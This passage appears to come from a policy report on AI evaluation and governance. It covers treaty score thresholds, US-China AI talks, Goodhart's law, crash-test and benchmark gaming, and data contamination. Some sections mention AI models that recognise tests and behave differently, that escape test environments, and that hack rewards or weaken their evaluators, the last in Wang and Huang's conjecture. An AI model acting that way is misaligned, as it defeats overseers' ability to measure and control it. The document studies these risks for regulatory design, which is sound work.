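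State A can get the same score with less risk of being caught by giving the model poor tools and a small computing budget, so that it actually completes only 55 tasks. If B's inspectors rerun the failures with the same settings, the model will usually fail again. The inspectors would have to recognise that the settings were poor, and A could plausibly reply that nobody has agreed what good settings are. The chance of discovery may well fall below 25%. One remedy is to let B's experts choose the settings and spend several weeks trying to improve the score, but they would learn a great deal about A's best model and might take home techniques that improve their own.

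The test will also become outdated. Its tasks may leak into training data, or ordinary models may become good enough to complete most of them, and a score of 60 will then no longer identify dangerous models. The states will need a new test, and each will prefer one on which its own models score low. If the treaty lets the old limit lapse while they negotiate, a state that wants to continue training can reject every proposed replacement, and a state that benefits from the pause can do the same if the limit stays in force.

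One solution is for the states to give the same models both tests before the old one expires. If models that complete about 60 of the old tasks complete about 35 of the new ones, the states can set the new threshold at 35. They would have to make this comparison while some models still scored near 60 on the old test, and agree on the procedure at the outset, before either knew which test would favour it.

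Finally, the treaty has to specify how a pause ends. A model that completes 70 tasks this year will still complete about 70 next year, so the condition for resuming has to be something other than a lower score, such as better safeguards. Scher and Thiergart suggest that ideal coordination might rest on international approval of a safety case, but find this hard to work out in detail while AI safety is still so poorly understood.

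### Measuring the pace of AI research

A treaty could also rely on measurements of how much AI research is already automated, instead of tests of whether a model could automate it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of this for its own work. It estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August.

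Unlike a fixed test, an index based on real work has no answers on which a developer can train its model, and it stays useful after models master a particular set of tasks. It is also closer to the subject of the treaty, since a model may do well on research tasks without changing how a laboratory works. Anthropic's figures suggest that states would have to take readings more than once a year. If they had taken them only each February, they would not have known in August that the share had passed a quarter.

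This measure is weak because people have to decide what counts as leading a piece of work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which a rival state would be unlikely to accept as evidence. Anthropic could publish its figure of 26% partly because nothing depended on it. If such a figure had legal consequences, a company could easily adjust it. For example, if the trigger were 25% and AI led 260 of a company's 1,000 equally sized pieces of work, reclassifying 11 of them would lower the share to 24.9%. The company might only need to have an employee approve a few more decisions, without slowing the research.

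The index appeared during a wider debate about slowing AI down. In his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Others have since gone further. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay in which Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of the technology.

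A limit on pace requires two measurements, which changes developers' incentives. Suppose states agreed that the share of AI-led research could rise by no more than 15 percentage points in six months. Anthropic's own figures would have broken that limit, with a rise of at least 25 points. If the company had claimed 12% in February, the reported rise would have been only 14 points. A developer always wants a low result when a fixed score triggers a pause, but under a limit on pace it wants a high result first and a low one later. Inspectors would have to check the starting figure as carefully as the final one, preferably before the developer knew it would be the starting point.

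### What governments have agreed

Governments have so far cooperated on how to test AI models but have not agreed on what should follow from a bad result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which doesn't include China, has run joint tests since 2024. In the first, members tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B in areas such as general knowledge and performance in several languages. A 2025 exercise examined whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks. These tests were meant to improve testing methods, and their scores had no legal consequences.

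The first exercise was fairly easy because the model's weights were published, so every institute could get the same model without seeing anyone's secrets. The institutes practiced running the same test in different countries, but the exercise did not show that they could verify a test of a rival's unreleased model.

The talks between the United States and China are newer and less specific. The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue in November and set up a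 channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American statement called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term. War on the Rocks (2026), a defence and foreign policy website, notes that the arrangements include no means of enforcement or verification.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent's prepared remarks for a 10 November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is a commitment to discuss methods, and neither country would have to run a particular test, share a score or delay a model. Bessent also warned that their interests and approaches would not always coincide.

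When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Bessent later told CNBC that the two leaders had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

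Binding test thresholds are still a long way off. VOA reports that Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Three days before he met Xi in Shenzhen, his Commerce Department issued new limits on remote access to advanced chips, and China objected.

UDN gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue. In the days before it, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the United States and China should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would move the talks from how governments test systems to what they require of developers, a subject Bessent's remarks had left out.

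### Whether exchanging tests would help

The case for exchanging tests rests partly on Cold War precedents. War on the Rocks compares the US-China arrangements with confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. A modest channel can also acquire new uses over decades. In 1987 the two governments agreed to create centres for reducing nuclear risk. They extended the centres' work to cyber incidents in 2013, and Barack Obama used the link in 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the US election.

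Test exchanges could start with problems on which the two countries have similar interests. According to China Daily, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested evaluating the risk of losing control of AI and testing models that may behave differently once they recognise that they are being evaluated. He also asked how developers can build test environments that a model cannot escape. Neither government benefits if the other's model escapes during a test. Sheehan thinks such exchanges could improve safety without requiring either side to accept binding limits.

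James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, told the same Brookings Institution event that arms control was the wrong framework for now. He said the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data they need to negotiate arms control. He preferred to discuss standards, principles and guidelines. Exchanges about testing might supply some of the missing data, but they could also replace harder commitments. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself. Such measures are also easy to abandon, as Russia showed in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement.

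The more immediate worry is that the exchanges will give away secrets. A serious cyber test may contain working methods of attack, and a test for biological weapons may show which steps a country considers hardest. Elicitation techniques are also valuable, because the prompts and tools that raise a test score can make a model more useful. A state that knows its rival's tests can train its models to pass them, or learn which abilities the rival doesn't check. These objections apply much less to general lessons, such as how to isolate a model from the internet or how many attempts to give it. Kyle Chan of Brookings recommends starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and adding more over time.

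Critics can also object that a joint test might make weak testing look respectable. Both governments want their own companies to succeed, so each has a reason to favour a test that its companies' models will pass. If they endorsed such a test together, developers could present a pass as proof of safety, and a government that later reported a flaw in it would embarrass its partner as well as itself. The danger is greatest if the governments publish joint verdicts on models, and much smaller if they compare methods and each remains free to reach its own conclusions.

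The two governments could limit both risks by testing a model whose weights are already public, so that neither exposes a secret model or declares one safe. Each would use its own methods on the same agreed set of tasks and share its score before deciding how much to reveal about those methods. If one team found that the model could complete 30% of the tasks and the other found 60%, the first would have good evidence that its methods were underestimating the model.

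## Why a test loses meaning once it decides something

When two governments jointly test a published model, the result is informative partly because neither gains from a particular score. When a licence, a contract or a pause depends on the result, the people being tested have a reason to change it. Scholars described this problem in economic policy and social programmes in the 1970s.

Charles Goodhart's version came from British monetary policy. Before 1971, economists had estimated equations relating the amount of money people held to other economic conditions. Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, recalls an earlier judgement that such equations were accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". In 1971 the authorities changed how they managed money, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience that followed troublesome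 and at times unhappy. His remark that such regularities collapse when they are used for control, now known as Goodhart's law, began partly as a joke at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Goodhart was struck that the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the quantities officials had chosen as targets, although the oil shock and high inflation would have disturbed these relationships anyway.

Goodhart's claim doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, made the broader claim that the more a social decision depends on a number, the stronger the pressure to corrupt that number, and the more the number distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. If a school's funding depends on exam results, a teacher might alter the marks, which corrupts the number, or drop subjects that are not in the exam, which distorts the teaching. An AI developer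 could likewise report a false score, or report a true one after moving its safety researchers to test preparation.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They often occur together, but a regulator needs to tell them apart because they distort scores in different ways.

### Regressional: high scores include lucky errors

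Every test score contains some error, so a rule that selects high scores also selects lucky errors. Suppose a model's score is its true quality plus a random error. Both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero, and their standard deviations are 1 and 0.5. The expected quality of a model with score s is then

s × 1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.8s

A model that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1.6, and the other 0.4 is luck. If a law is meant to admit only models with a quality of at least 2, and officials set the pass mark at 2, a model that just passes has about a 19% chance of meeting the law's standard.

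The luck grows with the number of candidates. If an agency picks the best of 10 models, the winner's expected score is 1.72, of which 0.34 is luck. With 100 models, the winner's expected score is 2.80, of which 0.56 is luck.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest of the four mechanisms to handle, because a tester who knows the size of the errors can discount the scores, as the formula does. The discount corrects the average but doesn't show which models were lucky, and Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no imperfect measure avoids the problem entirely.

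Car safety ratings are a rough real-world example of a top score that means less than it seems to. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, crashes cars into barriers and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, compared the ratings from one of these tests with deaths on the road. In frontal crashes, drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor, and drivers of cars rated acceptable were 11% less likely, so the top rating had almost no measurable benefit over the next one down.

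Luck is only part of the explanation. The test imitates a crash in which a quarter of the car's width hits an obstacle. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), the study had to count all frontal crashes because federal databases don't identify this narrower type, for which the benefit is probably much larger.

The distribution of the errors matters as well as their size. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) compares normally distributed errors, which are rarely very large, with errors that are occasionally huge. Normally distributed errors weaken the relation between score and quality only slightly. But if huge errors are common enough compared with huge differences in quality, then among the top scores, a higher score goes with lower quality.

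Suppose, as a simplified case, that 1 model in 100 has trained on the test's answers, which adds 5 to its score, and that every other model's score equals its quality. If quality has the same distribution as before, models that score between 2 and 3 have an average quality of about 2.3. Models that score above 4 average only about 0.3, because nearly all of them trained on the answers. An agency that bought the highest-scoring model would probably get a mediocre one.

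### Extremal: the relation fails outside the usual range

A score may track quality well over the range that testers have studied and badly beyond it. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, this can happen because testers fitted too simple a relation to limited data, or because the underlying process changes at some point. For example, a wind gauge may read too low at speeds above those it was built for, so its readings no longer indicate how much damage to expect. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind of failure as harder to anticipate than chance errors that inflate a score, because the change can be abrupt.

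IIHS's side-impact test is a partial example. *Comparison of Higher Severity Side Impact Tests of IIHS-Good-Rated Vehicles*, by Mueller, Arbelaez and colleagues, describes the original test, in which a 1,500 kg barrier was driven into the side of a stationary car. When IIHS introduced the test in 2003, about one model in five earned a good rating. Carmakers improved their designs until almost all did. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* reports that 20 small SUVs with good ratings in the original test had widely varying results in a more severe one. The old ratings were still true, but, as IIHS had expected, buyers could no longer use them to tell which cars would do best in the more severe crashes that still killed people.

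Tests are especially likely to mislead in rules for the most advanced AI models, because these models differ most from the ones used to check the test. Suppose a biology quiz accurately predicts how much practical help a model gives in the laboratory, for models that score between 20% and 60%. A model that scores 95% may be far more helpful, or it may be no more helpful than one at 60% because the remaining obstacles are manual skills. Nobody can tell which from the earlier results. Refusal rates have a similar problem, because the last few points of a very high rate may come from a model that also refuses harmless questions.

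### Causal: someone raises the score without improving its cause

A score is useful because something worth having usually causes it. If someone raises the score in another way, it no longer shows whether that cause is present. Manheim and Garrabrant call a case "causal" when the regulator's own action breaks the relation. In their plainest example, a teacher changes pupils' marks. In a less obvious one, a teacher trains pupils in general exam technique. Before the training, scores on two different tests were correlated partly because some pupils were better at taking tests. The training removes much of that difference, so a score on one test predicts the other less well.

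Goodhart's monetary example probably illustrates how a measure loses meaning once it is used to make decisions. The quantity of money had reflected what households and companies were doing. When the authorities began to steer it, it also reflected their actions, which the old equations did not account for.

The best-documented case of raising a score without an equal improvement in what it is meant to measure comes from car companies. In 2012, IIHS introduced a crash test in which a quarter of the car's width hits a barrier, and it tested only the driver's side. Thirteen manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of these then earned a good rating. In *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, Mueller and Nolan (2016) crashed seven small SUVs with good ratings on the passenger's side. Only one would have earned a good rating on that side,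 while three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor.

The main reason was that the barrier pushed further into the passenger's side of the cabin. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that in the worst performer, a Toyota RAV4, the maximum intrusion was 13 inches greater than on the driver's side, and the door came open. Two other cars looked the same on both sides but had much more intrusion on the passenger's side. The institute thought their makers had probably used stronger or thicker material only on the driver's side, which wouldn't be visible from outside.

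Some of the gap has innocent explanations. Three of the seven cars had similar structures on both sides, and the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals may brace the driver's side of any car. IIHS had also encouraged companies to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly. But a second comparison suggests that incentives also played a part. The RAV4 did well on both sides in an older test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier. Carmakers sell the same models in countries that drive on the left, where testers run that older test on the other side. Only IIHS ran the newer test, so no other organisation was using it to check the passenger's side.

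Manheim and Garrabrant would class this under their fourth mechanism, as a "cobra effect", because the carmakers did it, not the tester. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred them.

### Adversarial: the tested party works against the test

The adversarial mechanism covers anyone who responds to a measure with aims that differ from the regulator's. In the standard example, the Volkswagen scandal, diesel cars contained software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls only then. The laboratory measured the exhaust correctly each time, so using better instruments or repeating the same test would not have exposed the fraud. AI developers face a related difficulty because a model may itself recognise a test and behave differently.

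*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be much use. The car cases support that objection. A stronger driver's side protects drivers in real crashes, even if the maker ignored the passenger, while Volkswagen's software protected nobody. Both count as adversarial, but a regulator could reasonably tolerate the first and prosecute the second.

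The same reply expresses doubt that regressional errors are what Goodhart had in mind. This also seems right, because a score contains lucky errors before anyone makes a rule about it, and the rule does harm by selecting them. In the adversarial case and many causal ones, the rule itself gives people a reason to change how the score is produced, so a test's good record before the rule is weak evidence of how it will perform afterwards.

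### How much effort goes into preparation

Economists have a standard way to estimate how much effort a reward will divert. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that people with several tasks shift their effort from the tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy. In a very simple version for AI safety, a developer's score is a + b, where a is real safety work and b is test preparation. The regulator sees only the total and pays a reward of w per point. The work costs the developer a²/2 + kb²/2, so each extra point costs more than the last, and a small k means that preparation is cheap. The developer chooses a and b to maximise

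w(a + b) − a²/2 − kb²/2

The developer keeps adding safety work until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which happens at a = w. For preparation, the same reasoning gives b = w/k. If k is 0.25, then b = 4w, and preparation makes up 80% of the gain in the score. If a regulator doubles the reward, safety work and preparation both double, so preparation's share stays at 80%.

In this version, a larger reward always produces some extra safety because the two kinds of work don't compete for the same people, though in practice they often do. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts the economists' model to an AI agent with a fixed amount of effort. The agent's work has several qualities that matter, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A parameter λ measures how far the agent responds to the evaluation rather than to what its designer wants.

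The model can also describe a developer who has 100 hours to divide between a tested quality and an untested one. Each quality is worth twice the square root of the hours spent on it, so both have the same diminishing returns and the ideal split is 50 hours each. If the test rewards the tested quality at full value and λ is one half, the developer values the untested quality at only half its worth, and therefore spends 80 hours on the tested quality and 20 on the untested one.

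The total value falls by only about 5%, because the extra 30 hours of tested work still do some good. That loss would be tolerable if both qualities were ordinary product features. If the untested quality were the one that prevented a disaster, the assumption of equal value would be wrong and the loss could be far greater.

### Tests that applicants can falsify

Economists who study tests that applicants can falsify take the cost of cheating into account. Suppose a regulator wants to approve only models whose true score is at least 50. Approval is worth $10 million to a developer, and each point of fake improvement costs $1 million. Cheating is then worthwhile for any developer whose model falls up to 10 points short, so a pass mark of 50 lets in models with true scores as low as 40.

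If the regulator expects this, it can raise the pass mark to 60. Developers whose models have true scores below 50 would have to spend more on faking points than approval is worth, so the right models pass. But a developer whose model has a true score of 55 has to fake five points to get an approval it deserves. Everyone knows the reported scores are wrong, and an honest developer fails if its model's true score is between 50 and 60.

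The solution also works only if cheating costs every developer the same. If one developer can fake a point for $500,000, it can gain 20 points and pass with a true score of 40, while a more scrupulous competitor with a true score of 58 fails. A higher pass mark can therefore favour the developers that are best at cheating.

The regulator could also make failure less costly. If developers that report honest scores below the pass mark still have a 30% chance of approval after a second review, passing outright is worth only an extra $7 million, and nobody will fake more than 7 points. But the regulator will then approve some models that fall short.

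These adjustments work only if cheating is expensive. Faking a high score often is, unless the answers have leaked. But a developer that wants a low score on a dangerous-capability test can cheat by making less effort, which saves money. Shifting the threshold can't compensate for this, because faking another point never becomes expensive enough to stop the developer.

### Gaming the test and weakening the tester

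All these examples assume that the tested party doesn't affect the tester's ability to evaluate it. Wang and Huang name this situation after Goodhart and distinguish it from a second, named after Campbell, in which the agent makes the evaluation itself less effective. The agent can do this without tampering with any software, by producing work so long or complicated that the evaluator misses more of its flaws. A company could similarly send a regulator thousands of pages of test logs that the regulator's staff had no time to read.

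The preprint offers proofs only for the first situation. One result is that an agent with limited resources puts too little effort into qualities that the evaluation doesn't cover, provided that it responds to the evaluation at all and gives every quality some effort. The proof is sound under the stated assumptions and doesn't depend on how developers trained the agent. The preprint also includes a less reliable corollary, that an agent will put too little effort into a tested quality if the evaluation rewards that quality at less than its true value. In the 100-hour example, an agent would still spend 76 hours on the tested quality if it were rewarded at 80% of its true value, well above the ideal 50, because the untested quality is rewarded even less.

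Wang and Huang's second main result concerns agents that use many tools. They assume that each tool adds a quality to check and that a fixed share of the pairs of tools each add another, since one tool's output may be unsuitable as input for the next. If every pair adds one, 10 tools give 55 qualities, 20 give 210 and 100 give 5,050. Testers who can check only five qualities per tool would cover 91% of the qualities for 10 tools, 48% for 20 and 10% for 100. More generally, if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share covered falls towards zero.

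The arithmetic is correct, but its practical importance depends on how much the untested combinations matter. Many pairs of tools may interact in ways that hardly matter, and work on tested qualities can improve untested ones. A fall in the share of qualities tested doesn't by itself show how much harm the untested ones could do.

For the second situation, Wang and Huang offer two conjectures. The first is that an agent will begin to weaken its evaluator once the agent is capable enough. A weak agent gains more from doing the work, but as its abilities grow, extra work brings smaller returns and manipulation becomes more attractive. The second is that just beyond this point, a more capable agent might leave its designer worse off. Both conjectures assume that evaluation covers less as agents become more capable, which is plausible but could be false if evaluators improve too. Wang and Huang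 also say they have not verified a condition on which the general argument depends.

The distinction matters for regulation even without the conjectures. Testing more things improves the outcome if developers only game a fixed test, but if they can weaken the tester, some of the money spent on additional tests may be wasted.

### Legal wording that covers too much or too little

A rule can also fail because its drafters chose a poor proxy or because the technology changed. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, uses "governance misspecification" for a legal rule that relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. The term comes from AI research, where a designer may reward a system for something easy to measure and get unwanted behaviour. In one experiment, OpenAI rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing game. The agent drove in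 circles collecting bonuses, crashed repeatedly and never finished the race.

Legal proxies can be overinclusive, catching conduct the rule was not meant for, or underinclusive, missing conduct it was meant for. The paper uses a classic example from legal philosophy, a ban on vehicles in a park. If the ban is meant only to protect visitors from diesel fumes, it needlessly excludes electric cars. If it is meant to stop loud music, it misses portable speakers.

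The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 contained an underinclusive proxy. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place objects carrying nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". It soon became clear that the Soviet Union planned to exploit a gap in this wording. Its Fractional Orbital Bombardment System could send a missile into an orbital path and bring it down on a target before it completed a full circle. On the paper's reading, an object is not in orbit until it has circled the Earth at least once, so the system complied with the treaty. It also allowed an attack from a direction that American early-warning radar did not cover. The United States eventually extended its warning systems, and in 1979 the Soviet Union agreed to a ban that mentioned fractional orbital missiles.

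The negotiators presumably cared about surprise nuclear attack from space, and "in orbit" was a convenient way to describe it. The wording was precise enough for both sides to know what complied, so the Soviet Union also knew what it could still deploy. A treaty that banned models that complete 60 of 100 research tasks would have the same weakness. A state could build a model that completed 59, or one that did badly on those tasks but very well on similar ones.

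A proxy that covers too much can be just as awkward. In 2011, Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars. Its definition of an autonomous vehicle accidentally included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace the law.

A proxy can work well at first and then fail even if no one tries to defeat it. In 1991, the US government restricted exports of computers capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second, to keep supercomputers from countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. Ordinary computers soon became that fast, so officials raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994 and 7,000 million in 1996. Three more increases in 2000 brought it to 85,000 million, more than 400 times the original figure. By then, buyers could link many cheap computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers,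 so the speed of a single machine was a poor measure of what a foreign laboratory could do, but the government kept using it until 2006.

Companies can also design a product around a legal threshold. In October 2022, the US government required a licence to export certain advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions, the A800 and H800, in China. These were still useful for training advanced AI, which the government wanted to prevent, and a year later it restricted them too.

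Test thresholds could fail as the supercomputer rule did, even if every developer reported its results honestly. A score threshold that singles out dangerous models this year might apply to ordinary ones two years later. It might also miss a dangerous system made of several weaker models working together, much as the export limit missed clusters.

### When a distorted measure is still worth using

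A rule based on an imperfect proxy can still be better than no rule. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives the example of a 55 mph speed limit. Some drivers are safe above it and others are dangerous below it, but it is much easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely.

Crash ratings suggest that even a measure with known distortions can do a lot of good. When IIHS began the test that only covered the driver's side, about 10% of cars were rated good and 40% poor. It later added a rating for the passenger's side, and by 2023 nearly every car it tested was rated good on both. IIHS (2026) estimates that improvements made in response to five of its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. It compared death rates in cars with different ratings, then calculated how many more people would have died if the share of good cars had not risen.

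The institute was assessing its own programme, and some of those improvements might have happened without the ratings. It also claims a return of nearly 900 times its funding, but that figure excludes what carmakers and buyers paid for stronger cars. Even if the ratings saved only a tenth as many lives as estimated, they would have been worth having.

In the simple model of safety work and preparation, the net benefit to society depends on the size of the reward, w. Suppose each unit of real safety is worth 1 to society and preparation is worth nothing. With k at 0.25, the developer's total cost is 2.5w², so the net benefit is w − 2.5w².

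| Reward per point | Real safety work | Test preparation | Gain in score | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | −1.5 |

A reward of 0.2 gives the best result, although 80% of the gain in score still comes from preparation. If the regulator sets the reward at the full value of 1 per point, the developer does five times as much safety work as at 0.2, but wastes so much on preparation that society would be better off without the test. A regulator that looked only at scores would prefer the worst policy in the table, because it produces the largest gain in score.

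Distortions in crash testing are easier to tolerate than those in AI evaluation. Carmakers usually prepare for a crash test by strengthening some part of the car, so even a narrow response protects some people. An AI developer that trains its model on the test questions may raise the score without protecting anyone. Crashes also kill thousands of people each year, so researchers can check whether highly rated cars are safer. The worst AI risks have no comparable accident record to check scores against, and wrongly clearing a single dangerous model could do more harm than years of small improvements prevented.

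A distorted test can still provide strong evidence in one direction. If a high score on a hacking test triggers expensive security duties, the developer has no reason to inflate the score, so a regulator can act on a high score with some confidence.

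## How developers and models have responded to AI tests

Most of the evidence on how AI developers respond to tests comes from commercial benchmarks. A good score on one can bring publicity and customers, but it doesn't secure a licence or remove a legal duty. A legal test would give developers more reason to influence the result, but regulators might also punish those caught cheating. The distortion under regulation could therefore be larger or smaller than on commercial benchmarks.

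### Publishing the best of many results

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to score each model. On the usual scale for such scores, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, and one that leads by 10 points should win about 51%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers tested several versions of a model privately and published only the score of the version they chose to release. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. The study found no private versions from academic laboratories.

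To see how much this could help, they submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error, but a developer who picks the best of many scores benefits from such errors. The margins imply a standard error of about 11 points. If 27 equally good versions each had that standard error, the highest score would be about 22 points too high on average.

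LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues simulated much larger gains, but they give about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena says Singh and colleagues chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. The smaller estimates are more credible, and even gains of that size could move a model past several close rivals.

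This kind of luck fades on Arena because people keep voting after a model's release. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers may still test several private versions, but Arena marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A one-off licensing test would not correct for luck in this way. Willison objected in 2025 that developers who can hide the scores of rejected versions have an incentive to game the rankings, and that the public loses useful information about how well those developers are doing.

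Private testing also gives developers more of the site's questions and votes, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test that resembles Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

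LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. The experiment shows that training for a leaderboard can work, but not how much it contributed to any company's score. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and many of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters models on it.

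### Leaked answers and faulty questions

Contamination can raise a score even when a developer submits only one model. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024, contains 500 programming tasks drawn from public software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. Developers came to report their scores with most major releases. No law used the benchmark, but OpenAI tracks the same abilities under its Preparedness Framework.

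OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The company asked experienced engineers to review 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a function name that the task description didn't mention, and others checked for features that weren't in the description.

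About 82 of the full set of 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty. If no model could pass them without already knowing the answers, the highest score achievable through skill alone would be about 84%. A score well above that might indicate familiarity with the answers more than skill.

OpenAI also found evidence of such familiarity. It had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model mentioned in its written reasoning an option that the hidden tests required but the description did not mention, and correctly recalled which software version had introduced it.

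These findings don't show how much contamination raised the models' scores or whether anyone intended it. The tasks came from public code, which developers commonly use for training. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 had already disclosed that parts of several benchmarks had accidentally entered the training data.

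If a law used the benchmark, faulty questions could wrongly clear a model by keeping its score below a level that triggers further requirements, and leaked answers could do so by lifting its score above a required minimum.

OpenAI at first recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. By that estimate, only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass.

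OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people trust. But Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, also labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. If a legislature had written that benchmark into law in 2024, it would have needed a replacement within two years, and the obvious replacement would soon have failed too.

### Safety scores that track other things

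A developer can also raise some safety scores just by building a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning to calculate a capability score for each of 26 chat models. They ranked the models by this score and compared the result with the models' rankings on benchmarks that people treated as evidence of alignment, meaning how well a model follows its users' intentions. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the alignment benchmarks were hardly distinct from them.

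Both of those benchmarks give higher scores to answers that people prefer, and people tend to prefer competent ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a more recent paper by Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), covers tests with a clearer connection to safety. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Models' rankings on tests of ethics and bias tended to match their rankings on capability tests more closely than their rankings on other tests of the same subject.

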